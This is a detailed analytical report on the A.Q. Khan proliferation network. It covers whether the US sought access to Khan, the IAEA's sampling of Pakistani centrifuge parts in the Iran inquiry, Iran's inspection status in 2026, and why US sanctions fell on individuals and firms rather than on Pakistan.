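John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the clearest official statement on access to Khan at a House hearing on 30 March 2004. William Delahunt, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether American officials had been able to question Khan. "We have not asked for access to Mr. Khan," Bolton replied, according to the transcript on Iran Watch, a website about Iran's weapons programmes. He added that he did not think they should. He said that Pakistan was keeping its promises about the investigation "for now" and that the United States was not sovereign there. Delahunt answered that it did have leverage. Bolton also said that the pardon required Khan to cooperate fully with Pakistan's investigators. That condition did not entitle foreign investigators to question him.

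The Congressional Research Service (2005) gave a different account. The March edition of its report on Pakistan cited press accounts that Pakistan had denied American officials direct access to Khan. The May edition said that the administration appeared "largely to have acquiesced" in Pakistan's refusal, though elsewhere the Service recorded the officials' claim that they had never asked. Musharraf had ruled out an independent investigation when he announced Khan's pardon. His foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, later said that Pakistan would help the IAEA over Iran but would not let it "peep into our program", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The two accounts can both be true, because officials who expected a refusal had a reason not to ask. If Pakistan had refused a request, Congress would have wanted to know what they meant to do about it.

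It is harder to establish whether the United States later asked for direct access to Khan. In February 2005 Senator Olympia Snowe asked CIA director Porter Goss whether the administration had pressed Pakistan for it. Dawn's *US pressed Pakistan for access to Khan* reported his answer as a yes, but the quotes it included were evasive. Goss said he wanted to be "very careful", spoke of "continuous attention to this matter" and would not say whether Pakistan had agreed. At the 2006 House hearing, Royce said that Pakistan had put Khan off limits despite requests from the United States, the IAEA and others.

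Two newspaper reports the next month seem to conflict. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Washington was pressing Pakistan harder to let UN inspectors question Khan, after fresh traces of enriched uranium turned up on equipment from an Iranian military site. Ten days later, Dawn's *US has not sought access to Qadeer* cited unnamed Pakistani sources who said that nobody in the Bush administration had ever asked for access to him. Perhaps Washington was asking on the IAEA's behalf and not for its own investigators. The Pakistani sources also had a reason to deny that their government was under pressure. In June 2007, Ackerman and several other members of Congress demanded access to Khan, Dawn reported.

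The only known American request after the court order of February 2009 came in September 2010, when Cameron Munter, Obama's nominee as ambassador to Pakistan, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would raise again "our repeated requests" to interview Khan. A Pakistani spokesman replied that Khan was "a closed chapter" (Yousaf 2010, *FO rules out foreign access to AQ Khan*). Munter did not say when the earlier requests had been made, but his words are hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington had never wanted access. Most likely, American officials did not ask in the first weeks, when Khan's information was fresh, and asked later, when his associates had had time to destroy their records.

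### Why relayed answers were a poor substitute

Sherman said in 2006 that foreign investigators had been able to ask Khan only a few questions, which he could answer at his leisure. An interrogator could have done much more, such as pressing him on conflicting dates for the shipments to Iran. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who briefed Pakistani journalists on the confession, reportedly said that Khan had supplied Iran from 1989 to 1991, but Tahir said he shipped the two containers to Iran in 1994 or 1995.

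An investigator in the room could have let Khan commit to Kidwai's dates before bringing up the containers. The investigator could then have asked who packed them, who let them out of the laboratory and who else took a share of the money, and checked each answer with another witness. A lie on one point might have exposed a lie on another. An investigator writing to Islamabad had to set out the evidence in advance, which gave Khan and Pakistani officials a chance to agree on a story that fitted it.

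Pakistani officials also decided what to leave out, and they had an army and a weapons programme to protect. According to Dawn's sources, Khan's interrogators focused on the secrets he had leaked rather than the money he had made. That made sense for Pakistan, which needed to know how much of its technology had got out. But outside investigators would also have wanted to trace the money, because a payment that matched no known sale could point to an unknown customer.

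A direct interview would also have had limits. Khan changed his story repeatedly once he could talk to journalists, and Pakistan would probably have insisted on having its officials present. But investigators can learn even from a false answer if they know who gave it and can test it. They could not reliably do either with the answers Pakistan passed on.

### Who had the weapon designs

Two years after the pardon, *Prepared Statement of Mr. David Albright* (2006) listed the questions investigators still could not answer. The most serious was who had received designs for a nuclear weapon. The documents in Libya reportedly gave step-by-step instructions for assembling a 1960s implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of highly enriched uranium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Nobody outside the network knew whether Iran or North Korea had the same documents.

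The Congressional Research Service cites a 1991 German intelligence investigation, which concluded that Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, had obtained information from Pakistan on melting uranium. Bomb-makers melt the metal to cast it into a bomb's core. If the Germans were right, this information left Pakistan in the late 1980s, more than ten years before Libya received its documents.

Then a second, more compact bomb design turned up on computers belonging to the Tinner family in Switzerland. Arms Control Wonk identified it as Pakistani when the news broke in June 2008. A smaller bomb is easier to fit on a missile, and Iran and North Korea both had missiles. The design was also in electronic form, as the IAEA had feared. Albright had warned in 2006 that the network's "virtual library" of designs and manuals could become the core of a new smuggling ring.

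The discovery did not show that any government had bought the compact design, but no one could rule it out. Inspectors who know how many centrifuges a factory made can work out how many are missing, but they cannot do this with a file, because copying it leaves the original in place. Swiss authorities destroyed files they had seized from the Tinners but could not know whether other copies existed. Khan could have said who had made the copies, who had kept them and which customers he had offered them to. He could not have accounted for copies made without his knowledge, but a list of names would have given investigators somewhere to start. His account of the copies was probably the greatest single loss from the lack of access to him.

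### Whether there was a fourth customer

Iran, Libya and North Korea are the three known customers. At the 2006 hearing, Weiss said that Khan and his associates had also visited Syria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Chad, Mali, Algeria, Niger and Sudan, among others, and that Washington needed to know what they had done there. The trips alone prove little, since a visitor from KRL might, for instance, have gone to Niger to buy uranium, which is mined there. Ackerman told the same hearing that the CIA had recently revealed sales to Syria, but Albright treated Syria as an open question in his statement that day.

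Albright also raised the possibility that the network had helped al-Qaeda before the fall of the Taliban, though he offered no evidence. The Congressional Research Service wrote that members of al-Qaeda had reportedly met Pakistani nuclear scientists, but its report does not connect those meetings with Khan.

The most surprising candidate for Khan's fourth customer is India, which Joshua Pollack, an American arms control analyst, named in a 2011 article for Playboy. Pakistan had built its bomb because of India, so it is very unlikely that any Pakistani leader approved such a sale. If it happened, either Khan was willing to sell to his country's main enemy or his suppliers were selling without telling him. In the second case, he might have had nothing useful to say, and investigators would have learned more from the suppliers.

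### How much North Korea received

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had started a centrifuge programme in 2000 and begun seeking materials in large quantities in 2001. The agency said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. Outsiders did not know how much of this depended on Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service cites a press report that Pakistan had exported 2,000 to 3,000 rotors, while Musharraf admitted in his memoir to nearly two dozen centrifuges.

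Making enough uranium for one bomb a year takes 600 to 800 P-2 centrifuges, so a plant making enough for two would need about 1,200 to 1,600. A shipment of 2,000 P-2 rotors could therefore have supplied the most difficult part of every centrifuge in the plant that the CIA described. The same number of rotors for the weaker P-1 would have supported less production. Two dozen centrifuges, by contrast, would have been useful mainly as models to copy, and North Korea would still have had to learn to make its own.

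Khan could have said which centrifuge models he sent to North Korea, how many, and whether his staff had trained North Koreans to build more, but not what they built afterwards. North Korea had had years to expand its programme on its own by the time Hecker saw the plant in 2010, so Khan's answers would have been a much better guide to the programme as it stood in 2004 than in 2010.

Khan might also have settled where Libya's uranium hexafluoride came from, since his network had delivered it. American officials and IAEA experts strongly suspected that the network had carried it from North Korea. If so, North Korea could already make the gas, and its programme was further advanced than its purchase of rotors would suggest.

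### Where the missing equipment went

Albright thought workshops might have made finished or partly finished centrifuge parts that never reached Libya. These parts might be in storage or with another customer. Investigators could not be sure they had found all the workshops, and several inquiries started so slowly that members of the network had time to destroy documents.

Pakistan made the problem worse by refusing to say what it had bought through the network for its own programme. Suppose investigators found that a workshop had sent 1,000 parts to Dubai and that only 600 had reached Libya. Without Pakistan's records, they could not tell whether the other 400 were in Pakistan's own enrichment plant or in a country nobody suspected.

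Weiss told the 2006 hearing about a document, reported by the Guardian, that four European intelligence services had prepared in July 2005. It said that since the start of 2004 Pakistan had been buying a wider range of goods than its nuclear weapons programme required. This was worrying because Khan's exports had begun with surplus orders, though the agencies may have underestimated what Pakistan needed. As late as January 2009, Berman warned that the network's equipment and technology might still be in circulation, according to Capital FM's *Obama must up fight against nuclear trade*.

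Khan may not have been the best witness on this subject. He had left much of the manufacturing and shipping to others and might not have known where a particular crate had gone. The supplier records that Sherman wanted from Pakistan would have been more useful.

### How far other sources filled the gap

The administration could reply that it had other ways to learn about the network. Bolton told the House committee that investigators were gathering information about it in several places besides Pakistan. Libya had opened up its nuclear programme, Malaysia had questioned Tahir, and American intelligence agencies had watched the network for years and had sources inside it.

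The reply is strongest on Libya. Albright, who wanted much more from Pakistan, agreed that investigators had a relatively complete understanding of what the network had supplied to Libya. Inspectors could check the Libyans' disclosures against the equipment, and Tahir's account added details about the Malaysian and Dubai parts of the trade.

Neither source provided much information about North Korea, and the IAEA had to investigate Iran without the openness Libya had shown. Tahir's evidence reached Washington second-hand, at least at first. The New York Times reported in December 2004 that American officials had not been able to question him either.

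Even the intelligence on Libya had gaps. Albright described how the Tinners allegedly had an unwitting Swiss company make a centrifuge component from material ordered by a Singapore trading firm. A member of the network in Turkey built the component into motor assemblies and sent them to Dubai, where they went aboard the BBC China. American agents knew about the Malaysian parts on the ship but not about the motor assemblies, which reached Libya. Investigators could find out about them because Libya had decided to cooperate, which a customer that wanted to keep its purchases secret would not have done.

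The US government may have known more than it disclosed. At Bolton's hearing, the Florida Republican Ileana Ros-Lehtinen said that the committee's chairman and senior Democrat had received classified briefings on the Khan affair, and Goss offered to answer one of Snowe's questions about the network in private. Some of the gaps on Albright's list may therefore have been smaller than they looked from outside. But Munter was still asking for an interview in 2010, which suggests that other sources had not filled them.

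## What the network's records and parts showed about Iran

Pakistan refused interviews with Khan but helped the IAEA investigate what his network had sold to Iran. The agency reported to its governing board every few months, so outsiders can see what help Pakistan gave, when, and how much difference it made. The inquiry began with microscopic particles of uranium.

### How particles can reveal their origin

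In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) at Natanz and at the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges. Iran said that its own centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent and that the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from the network. If that was untrue, Iran had either made highly enriched uranium in secret or imported some without declaring it.

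Inspectors could test Iran's story because centrifuges leave traces that are very hard to remove. Inspectors take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with a clean cloth, and a laboratory then measures the uranium isotopes in single particles from the cloth. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye in March 2003 and renovated part of the workshop before allowing it in August, but they still found particles there.

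The share of uranium-235 shows how enriched uranium is, while the share of uranium-236 gives a clue to where it came from. Uranium-236 is almost absent from natural uranium but forms inside reactors, so a raised level suggests that an enrichment plant used uranium recycled from reactor fuel. Two plants that enrich uranium to the same level can therefore leave different traces.

By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples in Iran. It described the results in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), one of a long series of reports with similar titles. Several results favoured Iran's account:

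- Imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium.
- Particles of about 54 per cent uranium-235 turned up on imported parts and also inside the pilot plant at Natanz before it had started running, so the plant could not have made them.
- Samples from Kalaye and from imported parts contained uranium enriched to as much as 70 per cent but practically no depleted uranium, the waste that enrichment leaves behind.

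Particles of about 36 per cent uranium-235 were harder to explain. They came mainly from one room at Kalaye and from machines Iran had moved out of the workshop. In June 2004 the IAEA thought it was unlikely to be able to trace them to the country that had supplied most of the parts. The agency's reports did not name this country, but it was clearly Pakistan.

The IAEA already had some measurements from what it called a possible country of origin. Like the Iranian samples, they showed raised uranium-236, but at a different level. To settle the matter, the agency needed to test Pakistani centrifuges itself. If they carried the same mixtures of isotopes as the Iranian samples, Iran's story would look much stronger. If not, the agency would have to look harder at its other explanations: secret enrichment in Iran, undeclared uranium imports, or contaminated equipment from another supplier.

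### The parts from Pakistan

In November 2004 the IAEA disclosed that it had asked to take samples from centrifuges in the country of origin and expected an agreement shortly. On 1 March 2005 Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's head of safeguards, told the board that the agency and that country had agreed on how to sample "a number of old centrifuge components" (*Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*).

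On 14 March, Pakistan's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Jalil Abbas Jilani, called reports that the country would send centrifuge parts for testing "entirely baseless", according to VOA's *Pakistan Will Not Send Centrifuges for Testing* (2005). Ten days later, Musharraf said on television that Pakistan was considering sending them. Jilani then confirmed that the IAEA had formally requested the parts "sometime back", as Dawn's *Islamabad gets IAEA request for N-parts* reported. That same spring, Washington announced that it would sell Pakistan F-16s. Foreign Minister Kasuri promised Pakistanis that their own scientists would escort the parts and bring them home, according to Iran Watch's *News Summary on Centrifuge Contamination in Iran* (2005).

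The parts reached the IAEA on 21 May. In Dawn's *Centrifuge parts sent to IAEA* (2005), Jilani said they came from "an old and discarded centrifuge" that had no bearing on national security. He told Reuters, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that Pakistani experts would attend the analysis. An IAEA spokesman confirmed in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005) that Pakistan had also sent uranium samples.

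The IAEA's laboratory finished its analysis in early August. In September the agency reported that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad. Dawn reported that a Western diplomat had told the news agency AFP that the uranium "appears to emanate from Pakistan". *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited "the active cooperation of Pakistan".

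The test made less difference than this praise suggests. In November 2004, before the parts arrived, the IAEA had judged that its samples tended to support Iran's account of "much of the contamination". The Pakistani parts strengthened that judgement with evidence other than Pakistan's own measurements. The agency did not publish the detailed comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how close the match was. Pakistan also chose which parts to send, but this is a smaller weakness than it seems, because an unrepresentative part could easily hide a match but would be unlikely to create one.

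The parts did not explain the low-enriched uranium. Lewis (2005) thought the remaining puzzle was why Iranian-made parts carried mostly this kind. The IAEA had suggested that equipment used to check the quality of both imported and Iranian parts could have spread particles between them, but this does not explain why so little highly enriched uranium spread too. In February 2005, a diplomat predicted that the question would "probably never be solved". Samples from a site in a third country where the network had stored parts in the 1990s did not help either, because they showed no nuclear material. The IAEA wrote in February 2006 that this might be because the premises had since changed hands.

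In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for closing the remaining questions, and the IAEA published it that month. The plan treated the contamination as settled except for particles on equipment at a technical university in Tehran, though it did not explain the 36 per cent particles. By February 2008 the agency no longer considered the university question open. A repair technician who had been testing centrifuge parts may have carried the particles there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions persist on Iran's nuclear plans*.

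### The offer of 1987 and the shipments of the 1990s

The IAEA also wanted the network's paperwork. In January 2005, Iran showed inspectors the handwritten page recording the 1987 offer, but it did not give them a copy until October 2007. The offer included centrifuges, vacuum and electrical equipment, and the means to turn uranium gas back into metal and cast it. Iran said it had neither asked for the casting equipment nor received it.

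In November 2007 Iran gave the IAEA a letter that the head of its atomic energy organisation had sent to the prime minister in February 1987. The letter asked for complete confidentiality, and the prime minister endorsed it five days later. After interviewing Iranian officials and members of the network, the IAEA concluded that Iran's account of its 1987 purchases was consistent with the other evidence (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council*, 2007). But it had not identified who wrote the handwritten page, and it could not judge the original purpose of parts of Iran's programme.

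Records also showed errors in Iran's account of its larger purchase. Iran initially said its officials first met the middlemen in October 1994. Shipping documents then showed that deliveries had begun that January, and Iran, after checking an official's passport, said he had made two related trips in 1993. The documents listed four shipments in 1994 and 1995, which supports Tahir's dates over Pakistan's claim that the shipments ended in 1991. Either Khan had misled his Pakistani questioners or they had passed on a false date.

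The IAEA found that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods, but it could not establish who had proposed selling them to Iran. Iran said that the network had approached an Iranian company in 1993, while leading members of the network gave a different account of the events before the deal. Khan might have been able to resolve the discrepancy.

### The document on uranium metal

The papers that Iran showed inspectors in the autumn of 2005 included a 15-page document that, the IAEA reported, described how to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal and shape uranium metal into hemispheres. Two such hemispheres, made of highly enriched uranium, can form the core of a bomb, and the document seemed to have no place in a civilian enrichment programme. Iran said the network had included the document without being asked.

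Diplomats disagreed about how serious the discovery was. One European called the document a "cookbook" for a bomb's core, while others wanted more investigation first, Dawn reported. The IAEA (2006) linked the process to making weapon components but noted that the document gave no dimensions for them. Iran replied in March 2006 that only one and a half pages dealt with casting and that any ordinary workshop could do the work. That reply played down the most important detail, the hemispherical shape. Instructions for making hemispheres fell far short of a weapon design, but they showed that someone in the network was willing to help Iran with more than enrichment.

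Iran let inspectors put the document under seal in January 2006 but did not give them a copy until November 2007. The IAEA then sent it to Pakistan, the suspected country of origin, and was still waiting for an answer in February 2008. By May Pakistan had confirmed that it had an identical document, but the agency's report that month added nothing about how Iran had obtained its copy and still listed the matter as outstanding, according to Inter Press Service.

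Pakistan's reply made it much more likely that the document had come from Pakistan's programme. It did not show whether Iran had asked for the document, which was the most important question for judging Iran's intentions. The Inter Press Service article argued that the IAEA knew more than it admitted, because its investigators had questioned Tahir in February 2005 about the 1987 Dubai meeting, which he had attended. Tahir was a useful second witness, though Khan would have known much more about uranium metallurgy, the subject of the document.

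### The P-2 drawings and the missing years

The drawings for the more advanced P-2 centrifuge raised the possibility that Iran had a second, hidden enrichment programme. In October 2003 Iran gave the IAEA what it called a full account of its nuclear activities, but left out the P-2. It admitted having the drawings only in January 2004, after the agency asked further questions. Iran said it had done no work on them until 2002 because it was short of specialists and still struggling with the P-1.

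The agency's experts found this hard to believe. Iran had made the effort to obtain the drawings and had the technical ability to use them. Its contractor said he first saw them in early 2002, decided Iran could not make the steel rotors, and quickly designed a shorter carbon-composite rotor. He made seven, but he asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges and hinted at much larger orders. He said he was trying to get a good price. His speed and the size of his inquiries would have been easier to understand if he had started work earlier or if Iran had bought complete machines from the network.

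Iran's account of the drawings kept changing. It first said they had arrived in 1994, then in about 1995. In November 2005 it said it had not discussed the P-2 with the network between 1996 and 1999. Two years later it said the network had handed over the drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, to make up for the poor quality of its P-1 parts. Leading members of the network confirmed this version.

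By November 2007 the IAEA had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or components in the missing years, and it could not substantiate an earlier report suggesting that Iran had. It also found Iran's description of its declared P-2 work after 2002 consistent with the contract, progress reports and purchases it had examined. These findings count against Laufer's claim that Iran bought P-2 parts, but they do not prove that Iran left the drawings untouched for six years.

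### Where Pakistan helped

Pakistan's cooperation was selective, as the main items show:

| Pakistan's response | What the IAEA wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gave | Answers to written questions | Pakistan replied on paper, but the IAEA could not question Khan about the answers |
| Gave | Expert discussion of the particle results | Pakistani specialists went over the data in Vienna in 2005 |
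| Gave late | Centrifuge parts for sampling | The IAEA had asked by November 2004; Pakistan denied in March that it would send any, then delivered them in May 2005 |
| Gave late | A reply about the uranium metal document | The IAEA sent a copy in November 2007; Pakistan confirmed by May 2008 that it had an identical one |
| Withheld | Interviews with Khan | Pakistan refused throughout |
| Withheld | Records of its own purchases through the network | Pakistan would not say what it had bought |

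Pakistan helped most with narrow technical questions whose answers confirmed what it had already admitted. It had acknowledged the sale of P-1 centrifuges to Iran, so matching particles on an old machine revealed little about who had approved the sale or what else Khan had sold. An interview or purchasing records could have revealed both.

Pakistan's help also suited Iran. Kasuri said that Iran had joined the IAEA in asking for the parts, and Dawn noted that the results supported Iran's denial that it had made highly enriched uranium. The United States had treated such enrichment as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb. Pakistan's most useful contribution therefore weakened one of Washington's suspicions about Iran, which is some evidence that Pakistan was not simply telling its American ally what it wanted to hear.

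### Whether fuller help would have changed the findings

Receiving the parts earlier would probably have produced the same result sooner, which would have helped in 2004, when governments were arguing over how to respond to Iran without knowing whether it had already made highly enriched uranium. More samples from Pakistan might also have explained the low-enriched particles, but they were less likely to explain the 36 per cent particles, which the IAEA already doubted had come from Pakistani parts.

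Khan's testimony could have had more effect on the IAEA's conclusions about the P-2 and the metal document. If he had described sending P-2 components to Iran, and Pakistani records had supported him, the agency would have had to revise its account of the missing years. He might also have said whether Iran requested the metal document and whether the network offered Iran the weapon documents that went to Libya.

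The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), as quoted in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, says the agency found no sign of activities that it could trace directly to the metal document or to weapon designs from the network. This suggests a limit to what Khan's answers could have changed. If he had said that Iran asked for the document, that would have been evidence of Iran's intention in 1987, but not that Iran had used the document.

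The agency's most serious conclusion, which did not depend on Khan, was that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, as the IAEA (2018) later summarised. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, according to its news release on the assessment. Still, "directly" is a demanding test, because engineers who learned from the network's papers and then made their own drawings might have left nothing to trace.

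The lack of fuller Pakistani help mainly caused delay and left doubts about what Iran had asked for. Iran was the greater obstacle. It withheld a copy of the metal document for two years after inspectors first reported it, while Pakistan took about six months to answer a question about it.

### Iran's programme in late 2026

Inspectors now know much less about Iran's enrichment programme than they did in 2007, when they were making unannounced visits to Natanz. They have had no access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and more strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume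 Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). On 13 November the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Until inspectors return, the IAEA cannot verify how much enriched uranium or enrichment equipment remains at the bombed sites.

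## Why individuals and firms were sanctioned but the state was not

American law has one set of nuclear penalties for countries and another for people and firms. A country penalty applies only if the president determines that the country itself made a forbidden transfer, and Bush never made that finding about Khan's sales. He had also waived the main penalties on Pakistan in September 2001, two years before searchers opened the containers from the BBC China. He could still penalise members of the network, and his administration did so in January 2009, eight days before it left office.

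### The laws

At first, American nuclear sanctions mainly cut off aid to countries. From 1990 Congress added trade penalties, some of them on companies and individuals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) recounts. Sections 101 and 102 of the Arms Export Control Act, the two country provisions that mattered most in the Khan case, are in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, as is the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994, which applies to people and firms. The State Department's *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), a secret cable to the embassy in Islamabad that WikiLeaks later published, summarises the Export-Import Bank Act and two executive orders.

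In these laws a "non-nuclear-weapon state" is any country that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967, so the term includes Pakistan and India as well as Khan's customers. Reprocessing means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Measure | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver or ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 101 | A country delivers or receives enrichment technology without international safeguards and management | No economic or military aid, military credits or guarantees | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and that the country has given reliable assurances not to acquire nuclear weapons or help others do so |
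| Section 102(a) | A country delivers or receives reprocessing technology, or a non-nuclear-weapon state illegally exports goods for a bomb from the United States | The same as section 101 | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously damage nonproliferation aims or endanger security |
| Section 102(b) | A country gives a non-nuclear-weapon state a bomb, or design information or a component that it knows is for one; or a non-nuclear-weapon state obtains these things or tests a bomb | No aid (except food and humanitarian help), arms sales, military finance or government credit; limits on bank loans and exports; American opposition to international loans | For design information or components, the president certifies serious harm to vital interests; for whole bombs and tests, Congress must first authorise a waiver |
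| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | A person knowingly and materially helps others, through exports, to acquire a bomb or uninspected bomb material | The US government buys nothing from that person | After 12 months, the president certifies that the help has stopped and will not resume, or that vital interests require a waiver |
| Export-Import Bank Act | A person knowingly helps a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire either of these after 23 September 1996 | The bank does not finance or insure American exports to that person | The government certifies that the help has stopped and will not resume, or the appropriate foreign government takes corrective action |
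| Executive Order 12938 | A foreign person contributes materially to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or poses a risk of doing so | No US government purchases or aid, and no imports from that person | Reliable evidence shows that the activity has stopped |
| Executive Order 13382 | The same as Executive Order 12938 | A freeze on property under American jurisdiction | Circumstances no longer justify the freeze |

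Congress can also block a waiver under section 101 or 102(a) by passing a joint resolution within 30 days.

The penalties differ greatly in severity. Refusing to buy from a retired metallurgist has very little effect on him, whereas sanctions under section 102(b) can damage a national economy. Bill Clinton imposed those sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998. *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett 2001), a legal analysis for Congress, cites a US International Trade Commission study that found little overall effect on India but a more pronounced one on Pakistan, though the commission could not easily separate the sanctions from other economic troubles. The sanctions also threatened American wheat farmers, for whom Pakistan was an important market, and Congress exempted farm credits within two months.

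### Applying the laws to Pakistan

The reprocessing clause of section 102(a) of the Arms Export Control Act did not apply, because Khan sold enrichment technology. The clause on illegal exports from the United States concerns Pakistan's purchases for its own bomb, such as the electronic triggers that Asher Karni shipped. Another provision of the act stops arms sales to a country that breaks its binding nonproliferation commitments to the United States. It probably did not apply either, since Pakistan had not joined the NPT.

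Section 101 fits the centrifuge sales much better. KRL, a state laboratory, had supplied centrifuges that went to other countries after August 1977, the law's starting date, and nobody had put them under international management. The section applies regardless of what a country's leaders knew, but it requires that a "country" made the delivery and doesn't specify when an official's private sale counts. For illegal exports from the United States, section 102(a) treats the acts of a country's agent, or of anyone acting in its interests, as the country's own. A lawyer could argue that Congress left this rule out of section 101 on purpose, or that the head of a state laboratory acts for the state even without such a rule.

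Section 102(b) does not cover centrifuges. The U.S. Code defines a "component" as part of a nuclear explosive device and "design information" as unpublished information about the design of one. The weapon documents that reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002 almost certainly qualify as design information. The instructions Iran received for shaping uranium metal into hemispheres might also qualify, but they seem to have been part of the 1987 offer, and section 102(b) covers only transfers since mid-1994.

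To sanction Pakistan over the bomb design documents Libya received, the president would have had to determine that Pakistan had transferred them and had known what Libya wanted them for. The purpose of a bomb design is obvious, so the hard question was whether Khan's act could be attributed to Pakistan, since he had left KRL by then.

Neither section gives the president a deadline for deciding whether a country made a forbidden transfer. If he makes no determination, no penalty follows.

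### What the 2001 waiver covered

The president could not use the waiver in section 101 for Pakistan because he would have had to certify that he had received reliable assurances that Pakistan would not acquire nuclear weapons, and Pakistan had tested them in 1998. In October 1999, Congress passed a broader waiver in section 9001 of that year's defence spending law. It let the president waive, with no time limit, any sanction on India or Pakistan under sections 101 and 102, the Pressler Amendment, or the nuclear restriction in the Export-Import Bank Act. To resume arms sales, military finance and sensitive exports, he had to certify that the restrictions did not serve national security.

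Clinton used only part of this power. On 22 September 2001, Bush made the certification and waived the remaining sanctions, according to Jurist's text of *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan*.

Under its own terms and section 9001, the waiver covered sections 101 and 102 as a whole and had no expiry date. It would end if Pakistan tested another bomb or made a transfer that required a report to Congress under section 102(b). Giving Libya a weapon design would be such a transfer, but selling it centrifuges would not.

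It is less certain that the waiver covered centrifuge sales Washington learned of later. Bush waived "any sanction" in the two sections, and Congress did not list enrichment sales among the acts that would end a waiver. Both facts suggest that the waiver covered those sales. But the cable to Islamabad describes section 9001 as a power to waive sanctions "then imposed", which suggests that it applied only to penalties already in force.

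Whether the old waiver covered the sales would have made little difference to Pakistan's aid, because Bush could have signed a new one. But he would have needed a new waiver only after formally determining that Pakistan had delivered enrichment technology. If the old waiver covered the sales, he could leave open whether Pakistan had delivered it. Grimmett notes that Congress had given presidents a separate power to waive section 101 for Pakistan on grounds that arose before mid-1994. That power would have covered the first sales to Iran.

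A determination about the Libyan weapon documents would have had far greater consequences. The cable warned that it would bring back all the nuclear sanctions of the 1990s. Bush could have waived the new penalty for the documents by certifying that the penalty would harm vital interests. He could not have used section 9001 again to waive the revived sanctions for the 1998 tests, and section 102(b) gives the president no power to waive test sanctions without Congress. Grimmett points out that section 102(b) also does not provide for lifting them once a country has changed its behaviour.

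The administration therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that Pakistan's government had not supplied the documents. If it had concluded otherwise, it would have had to stop arms sales and most aid to a partner in the war against al-Qaeda, then ask Congress to restore them. This incentive gave officials little reason to look for more evidence, though it does not show that they distorted the evidence they had.

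Bush could also have determined under section 101 that Pakistan had delivered centrifuges, then waived the penalty. Reagan had done something similar in the 1980s, after a Pakistani agent broke American export law. Pakistan would have kept its aid, but the United States would have formally held the state responsible.

### The finding of insufficient evidence

The administration maintained that it had no evidence that Pakistan's top officials had been complicit in Khan's sales or approved them. The Congressional Research Service reported that, by May 2005, the administration had found too little evidence to trigger American nonproliferation laws. The administration's statements did not explain how the lack of evidence against top officials mattered under section 101, which applies to countries that deliver enrichment technology and does not mention their top officials. The administration may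 have thought that Khan's sales did not count as Pakistan's, or it may have relied on the waiver.

The January 2009 cable gave a more specific finding. It instructed the embassy to tell Pakistan that American officials had "examined carefully" Khan's transfer of weapon designs to Libya, had concluded that Pakistan's government was not involved, and had therefore not recommended sanctions on Pakistan. The embassy was also to warn that Pakistan could face "much more severe penalties" if evidence of its involvement emerged later. The cable probably singled out the Libyan designs because they were the only known transfer likely to end the 2001 waiver.

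The department prepared a weaker answer for journalists. Its spokesmen were to say that Pakistan had denied any part in the network and that the United States had "no information to refute this". That wording left open whether Pakistan's government had been involved.

### The penalty on KRL in March 2003

The administration had already considered nuclear sanctions once, over a possible transfer of Pakistani nuclear technology to North Korea. On 12 March 2003 it announced that the facts did not warrant them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Two days later Bush waived the coup-related ban on aid to Pakistan for that year. On 24 March the United States penalised KRL under Executive Order 12938 over its missile dealings with North Korea, banning all American trade with the laboratory for two years.

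The case shows that Washington could penalise a state laboratory, KRL, without penalising the state. The penalty had little effect on Khan, who had already left the laboratory. The United States did not penalise KRL again in 2009, although the laboratory had been the source of the network's technology. The department's spokesmen later said they could not comment on individual decisions.

### The designations of January 2009

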